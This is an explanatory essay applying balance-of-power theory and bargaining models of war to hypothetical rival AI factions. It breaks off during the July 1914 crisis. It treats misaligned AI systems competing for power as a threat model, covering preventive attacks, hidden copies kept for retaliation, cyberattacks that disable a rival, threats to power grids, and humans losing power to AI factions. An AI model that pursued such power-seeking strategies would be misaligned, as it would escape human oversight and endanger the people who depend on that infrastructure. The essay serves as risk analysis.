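# Two or many rival AI factions: which balance of power lasts longer, and what it means for humans

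## What counts as a pole, an alliance and a stable balance

In a balance of power, rival actors hold one another in check so that none can rule the rest. For some sixty years, scholars of international relations have argued over whether such a balance holds better between two great powers or among several. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defended the common view at the time, that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers toward many. In the same decade, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that two powers keep the peace better.

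AI systems may one day be strong enough to confront each other as great powers do, either because they are misaligned (they pursue goals their makers never intended) or because a state or a company directs them. If several groups of such systems faced each other and none could win outright, the result would be a standoff, a lasting situation in which rivals neither fight a decisive war nor unite. No such standoff has happened, so any claim about whether one would last longer with two groups or with more, or which would be safer for humans, is an inference from theory, the history of states or simulation. These inferences can go wrong even before any evidence is considered, because "bipolar" and "stable" each have several meanings.

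### Rivals with nobody above them

The theory starts from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority above the rivals can make them keep their agreements. A firm can take a cheating supplier to court, while a state whose neighbour cheats on an arms treaty can complain, retaliate or fight. Two AI systems that belong to rival companies in one well-governed country are not in anarchy, but they would be if they became strong enough to ignore the courts and the police.

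Anarchy produces the security dilemma, in which much of what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. One state builds up its army because it fears attack. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the army is for defence and builds up too, which gives the first state more reason to fear attack. Robert Jervis points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that even a state that knew its rivals were peaceful today would have to consider that they might turn aggressive later, and it could not credibly promise to stay peaceful itself. So states with compatible goals can still end up at war, which *The Security Dilemma Revisited* identifies as one of Jervis's two essential arguments. If the same logic applies to AI systems, a set of factions would not be safe just because they all wanted only to survive.

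In his earlier article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to work out when restraint is more likely. In this model, two players each do best by exploiting the other, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals each choose to arm or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points; if both arm, each gets 1; if only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each rival scores higher by arming whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both arm and get 1 when they could have had 3.

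Jervis's first condition is that the gains from exploiting others are low. If the reward for arming alone falls from 4 to 2, holding back becomes the better reply to a rival who holds back. The choice then depends on what each side expects the other to do, which is another of his conditions. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint yields 3*p* on average and arming yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better once *p* passes one half. Another condition is that the loss from being exploited is small. If being caught unarmed yields −5 instead of 0, restraint is better only when *p* is above 6/7, or about 86%. A party that could permanently lose everything to a single betrayal would need to be nearly certain that its rival would hold back, and an AI faction that a rival could delete or retrain might well be in that position.

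A threatened actor can respond mainly by building up its own strength, called internal balancing, or by finding allies, called external balancing. For an AI faction, internal balancing would presumably mean getting more computing hardware, running more copies and improving its software. External balancing would mean a pact with another faction or with a human government. How much external balancing is possible depends on who else is available as an ally, which is one reason to expect the number of strong actors to matter.

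### How many powers, and how many camps

A pole is an actor strong enough that no other can ignore it or easily eliminate it. A system is unipolar if it has one pole, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has three or more. *Bipolarity and War*, Frank Wayman's 1984 attempt to reconcile the two sides of the 1960s debate, reviews ways of deciding which actors are strong enough. One can compare capabilities, such as national product and military spending. Critics object that money only buys tools, that power properly means getting another country to change its behaviour, and that the combined strength of allies may not equal the sum of their separate strengths. One can instead ask people how powerful they think each country is, on the theory that leaders act on perceived power. Alcock and Newcombe, who surveyed students and citizens in Canada and Latin America around 1970, found that the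 two methods largely agree, since national product and military spending both predicted perceived power very well. For AI factions one could count computing hardware, running copies, or access to factories and weapons, but there is no record of rivalry between such factions to check these measures against.

Wayman calls a system "power bipolar" only when two hostile powers are so much stronger than everyone else that each can defend itself without help. The United States and the Soviet Union met this test in the 1960s, since each could have struck back with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Athens and Sparta did not meet it, because both depended on other cities. Athens could not let the navy of its friend Corcyra fall into Corinthian hands, and Sparta's war effort needed the wealth of its ally Corinth, so Wayman classes the Greek system as power multipolar. Two leading AI factions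 that each depended on a third party, such as a state that made their chips, would look like a two-power system but might behave like a many-power one.

Systems are classified by alliance clustering as well as by the number of strong powers. Clustering is how far the actors have sorted themselves into hostile blocs, whatever the number of poles. Wayman pictures states as points in a space where distance represents hostility rather than geography. Researchers can estimate these distances from alliances, trade, votes in international organisations or questionnaires. A system is "cluster bipolar" when nearly all its members fall into two tight, mutually hostile groups, with few or none in between. It is "cluster multipolar" when the members are spread more evenly, so that many could act as go-betweens and many loyalties cut across the main quarrel.

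The two halves vary more or less independently, and Europe went through all four combinations in about fifty years:

| | Members spread out, many go-betweens | Two hostile blocs |
|---|---|---|
| **Three or more strong powers** | After 1919, before the rise of Hitler | Second World War |
| **Two strong powers** | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

During the Second World War, almost every major actor belonged to either the fascist or the anti-fascist coalition. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed one another against the Axis, however, so the system had two camps but more than two powers. By the early 1950s it had two camps and two powers. By the early 1970s the two superpowers were still far ahead of everyone else, but the blocs had loosened. The alliances had partly dissolved, and trade and other economic ties had shifted much further.

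Wayman expects the distribution of power to determine how large a war becomes if one breaks out, since a self-sufficient power can leave a reckless ally on its own. He expects clustering to determine how much war there is per year, because two tight blocs leave nobody in the middle. His statistics support this second expectation for the twentieth century but not for the nineteenth. Go-betweens can offer a meeting place, as France did in 1968 when the United States and North Vietnam needed neutral ground for talks. They can also propose terms that neither side could accept from its enemy. Crosscutting loyalties help too. Saudi Arabia and the United States disagreed over Israel, but both wanted to keep radical socialism out of the Arab world, so they had a reason to limit the disagreement.

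Wayman concedes that crossing loyalties can also make things worse. A party threatened on one issue has an incentive to inflame another and so split the coalition against it. His example is the Soviet Union, which was disliked in the Arab world for its communism but won favour with the more militant Arabs by arming them against Israel.

How many AI factions there are and how many camps they form are separate questions, and the answers may differ. Three AI factions could form two camps, with the hostility of a two-bloc system but without the self-sufficiency that Wayman credits to two superpowers. Two AI factions might have many states, companies and weaker AI systems between them that deal with both.

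Scholars use these terms in different ways. Some reserve "bipolarity" for the number of powers and use "bipolarization" for the blocs. Wayman calls a system unipolar when none of its members are hostile enough to fear one another. The word usually means nearly the opposite, that one power is too strong for the rest to check, which is the sense that matters for AI rivals.

### What "stable" can mean

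Deutsch and Singer define the stability of a system as the probability that it keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation becomes dominant, that most members survive, and that large-scale war does not occur. For an individual nation, they define it as the probability of staying independent and keeping its territory without much risk of having to fight for survival. These criteria are sensible, but they combine under one word several conditions that have often not occurred together.

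One measure of stability is how long the set of poles lasts. Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia were the great powers of Europe both before the French Revolution and after 1815. Their system was very stable by this measure, though they spent most of the intervening years fighting enormous wars with one another. During the Cold War, the two superpowers never fought a major war against each other, but their bipolar order ended within half a century, when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

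A balance of power can last, and its main powers can stay at peace with each other, while weaker parties are destroyed. Russia, Prussia and Austria took all of Poland's territory in three partitions between 1772 and 1795. They did so partly to avoid war with each other, and they did not fight each other over it. Deutsch and Singer cite Arnold Toynbee's figures for the Italian city states, which fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527. The system was still multipolar with ten states, but sixty or more had disappeared.

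It makes sense, then, to score separately how long the set of poles lasts, how rarely the poles fight a major war, and whether weaker parties survive. What happens to humans depends mostly on the third. If humans were weak relative to a group of AI factions, a long peace among the factions might rest on an agreed division of what humans now control. That peace would count as a success on a single stability score. Even Deutsch and Singer's definition, which requires only that most members survive, could be met if humans did not.

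Another limit of the older argument is that Deutsch and Singer set aside radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. This simplification is tolerable for states in some periods, but it may leave out the most important factor in a balance between AI systems that can improve their own software.

### What counts as one AI faction

An AI faction is a group of AI systems that acts together for shared goals and takes no orders from other such groups. The systems may be misaligned and act for themselves, or a state or company may direct them. Humans are part of the pole only in the second case. When a government directs the systems, for example, the pole is the state together with its AI, and some humans give the orders.

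AI factions are harder to count than states, which have borders, capitals and seats at the United Nations. Many identical copies of one model can run at once, and they might behave as a single actor or work for different customers on opposed tasks, each following its own instructions. Different models from one developer are also hard to count, because a newer model may not share its predecessor's goals and the developer may be using one to watch the other. Systems under the same state's command can be counted as one faction, but only as long as they obey it.

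Suppose two rival states each rely on two AI developers, and each developer runs ten thousand copies of its model. There are two factions if we count by chain of command and four if we count by developer. If each copy pursued its own task without regard to the others, there would be forty thousand actors, hardly any of them strong enough to be a pole. If all the systems had secretly agreed to cooperate, which might be easier for them than for states because of their copying and shared origins, there would be one faction and no standoff, whatever the two governments believed. The right count depends on whose orders the systems would follow in a conflict. An outside observer would see the same machines in every case and might not be able to tell which count was right until a conflict began.

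A faction is also not a pole if others can easily eliminate it. An example is a group of AI systems with its own goals but only a small amount of computing hardware, which a government could switch off in an afternoon.

Writers on AI risk often call any future "multipolar" if no single system dominates, even one with two factions, which students of great powers would call bipolar. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a multipolar scenario in this broad sense, in which many AI systems compete for power with one another and humans may be left with none. Humans could lose power this way even if the systems were not allies and shared no aim. The systems could hold one another in a fairly even balance without any of them having a reason to restore power to people who can no longer help or threaten it.

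## How two powers hold each other in check, and how that fails

Waltz's case for two powers rests on few assumptions. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he treats each state as a single actor that wants at least to survive, ignores its ideology and form of government, and asks what changes when the number of great powers changes. He does not assume that states crave power, because the security dilemma is enough to make them arm, form alliances and sometimes fight. An AI faction that wanted only to keep running would fit these assumptions about as well as nineteenth-century Prussia did, so it is reasonable to try the argument on AI.

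### Why two powers watch each other closely

With two great powers, each knows who threatens it. In 1938, when there were several great powers, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain could describe the crisis over Czechoslovakia as a quarrel among faraway people the British knew nothing about. Waltz points out that President Truman could not say the same of Korea when the North invaded the South in 1950, because a gain for one superpower's side looked like a loss for the other.

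When there are only two great powers, neither can rely on another state to resist its rival. Among several great powers, a threatened state may hope that another will take on the burden of resisting, which scholars call buck-passing. During the Cold War, only the United States could resist the Soviet Union, and vice versa, so each answered the other's moves quickly. When communist guerrillas fought the Greek government, the Americans answered with the Truman Doctrine, a promise to support countries resisting communism. When Moscow tightened its control of Eastern Europe, they answered with the Marshall Plan, which sent economic aid to Western Europe, and with the North Atlantic Treaty. Moscow replied with the Cominform, an organisation of communist parties, and later with a military alliance, the Warsaw Pact. The Soviets also blockaded Berlin in response to a Western plan to create a West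 German government. Waltz takes these crises as a good sign, because a crisis happens when one state is determined to resist a change that another wants. Where interests clash, he worries more about an absence of crises.

Each superpower also relied mainly on its own strength. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz contrasts this with systems of three or more powers, where states depend on allies as well. Leaders in those systems must estimate the strength of more rivals and guess how well each coalition will hold together.

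The Suez crisis of 1956 shows how a leading power that depends little on its allies can oppose them. Britain and France, acting with Israel, attacked Egypt after its government nationalised the Suez Canal. They hoped that once the attack was under way, the United States would have to support or at least tolerate it. Washington opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do so because Britain and France needed American protection far more than the United States needed theirs. Germany in 1914 could not have treated Austria-Hungary this way without risking the loss of its one major ally. Waltz concludes that rigid alliances left the two leading powers free to choose their own policies. Powers that can change partners have to shape their policies to please both their current partners and those they hope to win.

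He adds that very large powers depend less on foreign trade, so they have fewer reasons to quarrel. This argument may not apply well to AI factions that run on chips from the same few factories, since each would have a strong interest in controlling those factories.

A power can know who its enemy is and still misjudge the enemy's strength. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) traces much of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to such a misjudgment. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan knew it was stronger than that, because it had excellent intelligence on Russian forces and had recently reformed its own army. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could have spoiled its plan by explaining how it meant to win. An AI faction whose best weapon was an undiscovered flaw in its rival's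 software would have the same problem, because the rival could repair the flaw as soon as it heard of it.

### Overreaction against miscalculation

Two powers that watch each other this closely will sometimes overreact. Waltz accepts this drawback. He considers overreaction the typical danger with two powers and miscalculation the typical danger with many, as when an aggressor hopes that its opponents will not unite. He thinks miscalculation is worse because it can let events run on until the great powers have to fight, while overreaction leads at most to some unnecessary weapons and "possibly the fighting of limited wars".

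This ranking is persuasive if the aim is to prevent war between the great powers, but less so for people who live where the limited wars are fought. The Korean War was limited for Washington and Moscow, but it killed well over a million people, most of them Korean. If two AI factions avoided attacking each other directly and fought over the territory, power plants or governments between them, humans might be in the position of the Koreans.

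John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, also prefers two powers, but he expects fiercer competition. Waltz thinks a sensible state wants an appropriate amount of power, since too little invites attack and too much alarms others. Mearsheimer thinks states can rarely tell how much is enough, so great powers try to gain as much as they can. He favours two powers for three reasons: fewer pairs of great powers can fight (two powers make one pair, three make three, and five make ten), power is usually spread more evenly, and leaders have less to misjudge.

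In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer argues that if states often behave recklessly, as Waltz allows, the world would be more competitive than the one Waltz describes. This weakens the claim that overreaction does little harm. Waltz observes that the superpowers, both with a reputation for impulsive behaviour, became cautious in every crucial case. He attributes part of this caution to bipolarity, but he doubts that bipolarity alone explains the long peace and gives nuclear weapons much of the credit.

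Counting pairs has its own weakness, because it ignores how other powers affect each pair. In 1898 Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. Waltz himself attributes their restraint to Germany, which stood to gain if they fought. With only two great powers, there is no third to make them hesitate.

### Copeland's objection

The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks major war depends less on the number of great powers than on whether a leading military power expects to decline. A state that is strong now but sees its rival growing faster has a reason to fight while it still can, especially if it believes its decline will be steep and impossible to reverse. It is likely to believe this if it leads in military power but trails in economic strength, population or resources. Political scientists call a war begun for this reason a preventive war.

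The number of powers determines how strong the declining state has to be before an attack makes sense. With one rival, it needs only a reasonable chance of winning, because no third state is strong enough to tip the balance by joining the other side or to take advantage of an exhausted winner. So in a two-power system, a declining state may attack even when the two are roughly equal.

When there are several great powers, others may come to the aid of a state that is attacked. Even if they stay out, a long and damaging war between equals would leave the winner weaker than the powers that didn't fight. Copeland therefore expects a declining state in such a system to start a major war only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others, perhaps strong enough to fight most of them together.

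The objection challenges Waltz's central claim that two powers stay in balance because each can answer the other's gains with its own build-up. A state whose decline has deep causes cannot do that, and with only one other great power, it cannot find an ally big enough to make up the difference. It must either accept the decline or fight early. Copeland also expects such a state to take a harder line in crises, which raises the risk of a war that neither side planned.

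### A declining power's choice, in numbers

A declining power would seem to do better by bargaining than by fighting, because war is destructive and the rising power would rather give something up than be attacked. A two-period example shows how bargaining can fail.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The prize might be territory or, for AI factions, computing hardware. A would win a war with probability *p*₁ if it fought now, and with a lower probability *p*₂ if it fought later. The winner takes the whole prize from then on. Each side loses an amount *c* by fighting, whenever the war happens, and both value the two periods equally.

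If A fights now, it can expect 2*p*₁ − *c*. If it waits, B will be stronger in the second period and will offer A only just enough to keep it from fighting then, which is *p*₂ − *c*. In the first period B can offer at most the whole prize, 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *p*₂ − *c* to A. The cost *c* is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so A fights now if

2*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 1.

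With *c* set at 0.1, the same strong starting position can lead to war or peace:

| A's chance of winning | Value to A of war now | Most that peace can give A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | A attacks |
| Falls from 0.8 to 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace |

In the peaceful case, B does not have to give up everything. If it lets A have 0.9 now and 0.6 later, A gets 1.5 in total, as much as it would from war, and B keeps 0.5 instead of the 0.3 war would leave it.

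In the other case, the two sides could still find terms they both preferred to war. If A took 0.8 in each period, A would get 1.6 in total and B 0.4, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 from war. But in the second period B could cut A's share from 0.8 to 0.2, and A would gain nothing by going to war over it. A foresees this, so it attacks now. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

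In Fearon's model, which has the same logic over an endless series of periods, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is the war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the world's oil could have demanded a great deal from a country that needed oil. The two sides in the model agree about their chances in a war and understand each other's motives perfectly. So the clarity that Waltz values in a two-power world does not prevent this kind of war, and it may help cause it, since the declining power can see that it will be weaker later.

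The example also shows where Copeland's claim about rough equality holds. A attacks if its total later loss, *p*₁ − *p*₂ in each later period, exceeds the most that B can concede now beyond A's chance of winning, 1 − *p*₁. If A's chance is 0.5 and there is one later period, A can lose at most 0.5, which B can concede, so A never attacks. If A's chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and there are two later periods, A loses 0.6 and B can concede only 0.5, so A attacks. With three or more later periods, even a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 leads to war.

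A third power, C, can remove A's reason to attack if C might take everything from the exhausted winner of a war. In the case where A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3, A no longer gains by attacking once C's chance of doing so is above about 23%. This is a simple form of Copeland's restraint, but it assumes that C is a danger only after a war. If C might attack A anyway, waiting becomes less attractive.

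The historical evidence only partly supports the idea that the presence of other great powers restrains preventive war. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Europe had at least five great powers in those years. Fearon himself thinks that preventive motives usually make leaders more willing to run risks and seldom cause a war on their own.

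### When giving ground or waiting is dangerous

The rising side has a reason to give away part of its new strength, because becoming less threatening can prevent an attack. Fearon sees this reasoning in the old European custom that a state that gained territory should let its rivals gain some too. A rising AI faction might share its improved software or agree to a limit on its hardware, if the other side could check that it had done so.

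Concessions are riskier when the thing conceded is itself a source of power. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the examples of the Golan Heights and Czechoslovakia, which put whoever gains them in a better position to demand more. In his model, two sides can still avoid war by conceding such things in small slices, since each slice changes each side's odds of winning only a little. War becomes likely when a single concession changes those odds a lot. By this reasoning, rival AI factions could bargain more safely over computing hardware, which is easy to divide, than over the only factory that makes a vital component.

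Two powers may also fail to keep a bargain when neither is declining, if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that each side wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first, and that fighting loses it the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. Each can then expect 0.6 of the prize from attacking, so each needs at least that much to keep the peace, and the prize is not big enough for two such shares. Threatening to punish a betrayal later does not help, since the victim may not survive it. Fearon doubts that states often face this problem in its pure form, because leaders have lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other quarrels harder to settle. Two AI factions could come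 closer to the pure form if one cyberattack could disable every copy of the loser.

### Why AI progress could make the shifts larger

Shifts in power between states usually follow economic growth, population and industry, which change over years or decades. An AI faction's strength might depend much more on its software. An improvement could reach every copy within hours, and if the systems did their own research, a better system could find the next improvement sooner. Either side might make an important discovery first. The danger is that one side pulls ahead quickly, since fast but equal progress would leave the odds unchanged.

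Two equally strong factions could grow at different rates, with one doubling its strength every four months and the other every six. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, the slower faction's chance would fall from one half to one third after one year and one fifth after two. Two equally strong countries that doubled their strength every four and six years would take 24 years to move as far apart.

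Speed matters because it leaves less time to adjust the terms. Powell shows that the risk of war depends on how much power shifts between one round of bargaining and the next. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize for good and both sides care a lot about the future, the declining side attacks when the shift multiplied by (1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, for example, the declining side attacks when its power would fall by more than 0.25 in one round. A fall of 0.3 in one round would therefore cause a war, but the same fall spread over six rounds would not, because the rising side could ask for a little more each time.

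In the extreme case, one rival becomes unbeatable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post about rival states, argues that the first country to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might gain such an advantage that nobody could hold it to its earlier promises. The post puts the chance of this above 50% for a country that got there alone, but this is a judgement, not a calculation. In the two-period example, a faction that expected its chance of winning to fall to zero would attack if its chance today was above 0.55. If the prize lasted ten periods, even a weak faction would attack, as long as its chance was above 0.11.

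These figures rest on the assumption that the declining side knows it is declining. According to the forum post, outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images but can hardly tell which algorithms run inside it. A faction that was falling behind might not notice, or might expect to catch up, and so have no reason to attack. A faction might also attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to pull away.

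### When secure retaliation removes the motive

A declining power has much less to fear if it can still do terrible damage after its rival attacks. Waltz calls conventional weapons relative, because a tank army's value depends on how it compares with the enemy's, and nuclear weapons absolute, because a force that can survive a first attack and strike back is sufficient however many warheads the other side adds. The mere possibility of losing its cities is enough to deter an attacker.

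In the example, secure retaliation makes war now much more destructive, and it limits how far a stronger rival can push the declining side later. Powell's condition shows how strong the first effect can be. If war would destroy at least half the prize, attacking would be justified only if the declining side's probability of winning were going to fall by more than 1, which is impossible.

However, the force must be expected to stay secure. The American Interest (2018) recounts that in the late 1940s and early 1950s some American strategists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union had usable nuclear weapons. The United States was then in the position Copeland describes, with one rival and a lead it expected to lose. It did not attack, so the motive alone is not enough to cause an attack, but the proposal made sense to its supporters only while the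 Soviet Union could not strike back.

AI could reopen that question for states, since one worry in the forum post is that superintelligence would let its owner disable other countries' nuclear forces. For AI factions acting on their own, retaliation would require something that survived an attack, such as hidden copies or weapons that the attacker could not reach. How long a faction could still retaliate would depend on how the leader's head start compared with the time needed to prepare an attack or a defence. If a faction expected its rival to find all of its hidden copies within a year, the faction would still have a reason to strike first, even if it could retaliate today.

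Retaliation that deters an AI faction could also be very dangerous for people. A faction might deter its rival by threatening to destroy the power grids and chip factories both need, but hospitals and water supplies depend on the same grids.

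## How three or more powers align, and what happened in 1914

With three or more great powers, a threatened state can look for an ally of its own size or hope that someone else will deal with the threat. Scholars who preferred many powers thought these extra options made war less likely. One of them, the American political scientist Morton Kaplan, set out rules for keeping a balance among great powers in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957). A power should negotiate before it fights, and stop fighting before it destroys another great power. It should oppose anyone who threatens to dominate the rest, and accept a beaten power back as a possible partner. Kaplan thought such a system needed at least five great powers. With that many, a state has a reason to spare an enemy it may later need as an ally.

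Nobody enforces these rules, though, and a power strong enough to beat all the others has no reason to follow them. The balance then depends on the others acting together in time.

### Why more rivals might mean less hostility

Deutsch and Singer argue that crosscutting loyalties are rarer in a two-power world, where every dispute sets the same two sides against each other and each comes to see the other as an enemy on every issue. A world with several powers also has more room for mediators, unless those powers form two fixed camps.

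Deutsch and Singer also argue that a government's attention is limited. If it divides its attention equally among its rivals, its only rival in a two-power system gets all of it, while each rival gets half in a three-power system and a quarter in a five-power system. If a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two can drift into an arms race or war, adding powers could push every pair below that minimum.

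The number of pairs that could fight, which worries Mearsheimer, grows at the same time. With *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each power gives each rival 1/(*n* − 1) of its attention. Whether the total risk of war rises or falls depends on how attention leads to war. If one attentive side is enough, as when a state plans a surprise attack, a pair's risk is proportional to one side's share of attention, and total risk is proportional to *n*/2, which rises with *n*. If both sides must be preoccupied with each other, as in an arms race, a pair's risk might instead be proportional to the product of the two shares. Total risk is then proportional to *n*/(2(*n* − 1)), which falls as *n* grows.

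| Great powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk if one attentive side is enough | Total risk if both must be attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 33% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

On these assumptions, adding powers helps against wars that grow out of mutual obsession and makes planned attacks more likely.

When each power has several rivals to watch, an arms race between two of them slows, but one that they all join may not. Suppose one of five powers builds 100 tanks, and each of the other four assumes that a quarter of them are meant for it. Each builds 25 in reply, where a single rival would have built 100. But if all five build 100 tanks at once, each faces 25 tanks from each of its four rivals, which is 100 in total, as many as it would face from a single rival.

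In Deutsch and Singer's model, a balance among many powers destroys itself in the long run, though two tight blocs are much less stable in both the short and the long run. They hoped that having more powers would give people time to find a better basis for order.

Waltz draws the opposite lesson from divided attention, which he thinks makes the miscalculation he fears more likely. An ambitious power can try to make gains without frightening the others into uniting. According to Waltz, the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg before the First World War and Hitler before the Second both hoped that their opponents would not unite.

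### Waiting for someone else to act

Game theorists study a simple version of buck-passing called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose several states watch a rival grow, and any one of them could stop it. If one does, every state gains 10 points, but the one that acts loses 5. A state watching alone would act, since it would end up with 5 points instead of 0.

When two watchers decide separately, each would rather the other acted. A state gets 5 if it acts, whether or not the other does. If it waits, it gets 10 if the other acts and 0 if not. Acting and waiting are equally good when the other acts half the time, so in the game's symmetric solution each acts with a probability of one half, and there is a one-in-four chance that neither does. With four watchers, each waits about 79% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 40%. The game is simpler than diplomacy, because real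 states can talk, and one state alone often cannot stop the rival. But it shows why resistance can become less likely as more states are able to resist.

Talking did not solve the problem in the 1930s. In 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a German region where the peace settlement after the First World War had banned German troops. The French foreign minister told the British prime minister that it was time for Britain to take the lead.

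*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder 1990) shows how much France and Britain lost by delaying. When Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia in 1938, he would have needed most of his army to defeat its 34 divisions. France, Czechoslovakia's ally, would have had a seven-to-one advantage in the west, where Germany's line of fortifications had 517 bunkers. But Britain offered no help, and France did not fight. The two countries agreed at Munich that Hitler could have the Czech borderlands, and six months later he occupied most of the rest.

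In September 1939 France went to war over Poland in a much weaker position. Germany now had 35 divisions available in the west instead of 8, and 11,283 bunkers. But this time Britain was promising to send an army, and French leaders believed that with British help they could hold off Germany.

The Soviet Union waited too, because Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time without Soviet help while Germany wore itself down. France fell within weeks in 1940, and he angrily asked his colleagues why it had put up no resistance. Hitler had conquered countries one at a time, and each victory helped him with the next. When he attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, 40% of German steel came from outside Germany's 1937 borders.

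### Going to war to keep an ally

In chain-ganging, a state joins an ally's war because it would be too weak without that ally. Suppose two rival alliances each have a strength of 5, made up of one power with 3 and another with 2. If the weaker member of one alliance starts a reckless war and loses, its partner is left with a strength of 3 against the other alliance's 5. The partner may therefore fight even though it opposed the war. A superpower with a strength of 9 would lose little by staying out of a war started by an ally with a strength of 1.

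Waltz thinks this happened in 1914. Germany depended on Austria-Hungary in this way, and Russia on France. Each power therefore had to adjust its plans to its partners' fears, and any of them could commit the others to war.

Waltz's theory accounts for both world wars, but Christensen and Snyder object that it predicts two opposite errors, helping allies too readily and leaving the fighting to others, without specifying which to expect. They argue that the choice depends on whether leaders believe attack or defence is easier. If attack looks easier, an ally might fall in weeks, so its partners must help at once and with everything they have. If defence looks easier, the ally can probably hold out alone and the attacker will be exhausted even if it wins, so it makes sense for the partners to wait.

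| | 1914 | 1938–39 |
|---|---|---|
| Common belief | Attack wins quickly | Defence holds for a long time |
| What the fighting showed | Defence was strong | Armoured attack could win quickly |
| Germany's approach | One decisive blow against France, then Russia | One isolated victim at a time |
| Its opponents | France and Russia fought at once | Each tried to leave the main burden to others |

Two cases are not much evidence for a theory designed to explain the difference between them. Changes within single countries are better evidence. In 1910 the Russian general staff opposed a hasty offensive to help France, although it expected Germany to aim its main attack at Russia. A year or two later it expected Germany to attack France first, which should have made waiting more tempting. Yet Russia tied itself more closely to France, because its planners now feared that France could be beaten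 quickly. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready, and Germany destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the English Channel and a strong navy, could wait longer and planned to send only about four divisions to France.

Other explanations fit less well. Ideology can't explain why France and the Soviet Union failed to unite in the 1930s, because republican France had allied closely with the tsar. Reluctance to accept casualties can't explain Stalin's choice either.

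Beliefs about defence may sometimes have been an excuse for passing the buck, as Christensen and Snyder admit. In 1938 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, warned French politicians that attacking Germany's western line would mean another Battle of the Somme, but that September he assured the British that a joint attack would succeed. He seems to have fitted his estimate to his audience.

### From flexible partners to two blocs

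After Germany unified in 1871, Europe's great powers were Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, with Italy a weaker sixth. For the next two decades, their alliances and rivalries overlapped. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck allied with Austria-Hungary in 1879 but also kept agreements with Russia, Austria-Hungary's rival in the Balkans. Italy joined Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1882 although it wanted Austrian territory. Britain had colonial disputes with both France and Russia and stayed outside the continental alliances.

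These crossing ties made mediation possible. After Russia defeated the Ottoman Empire in 1878, Britain and Austria-Hungary objected to the size of Russia's gains. Bismarck hosted a congress in Berlin where the powers agreed to reduce them and avoided a wider war.

Europe's alignments then gradually became more fixed. In 1890 Germany let its last treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 Russia and France had made a military alliance. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, partly out of concern about Germany's growing navy. Europe still had six great powers, but five of them now clearly belonged to one of two groups, and Italy was an unreliable member of one.

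The alliance between France and Russia also became tighter. France gave Russia little support in the 1909 crisis over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and Russia was lukewarm when France confronted Germany over Morocco in 1911. But French leaders came to think that war with Germany was close to inevitable, and that losing Russia's help was more dangerous than getting caught up in its quarrels. In 1912 the French leader Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. Some French officials even preferred a war over the Balkans, because Russia would then be certain to take part.

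Germany's war plan linked the two fronts. An earlier German commander, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, had planned a limited attack on Russia while German troops defended the border with France. If France did not attack, the war might stay in Eastern Europe. Alfred von Schlieffen thought France would break through, so he planned to defeat France before Russia could assemble its army. Under his plan, any war with Russia would begin with an attack on France.

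### The July crisis, step by step

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and wanted to crush it, but Russia might come to Serbia's aid. On 5 and 6 July, Germany promised to support whatever Austria-Hungary decided, a promise historians call the "blank cheque".

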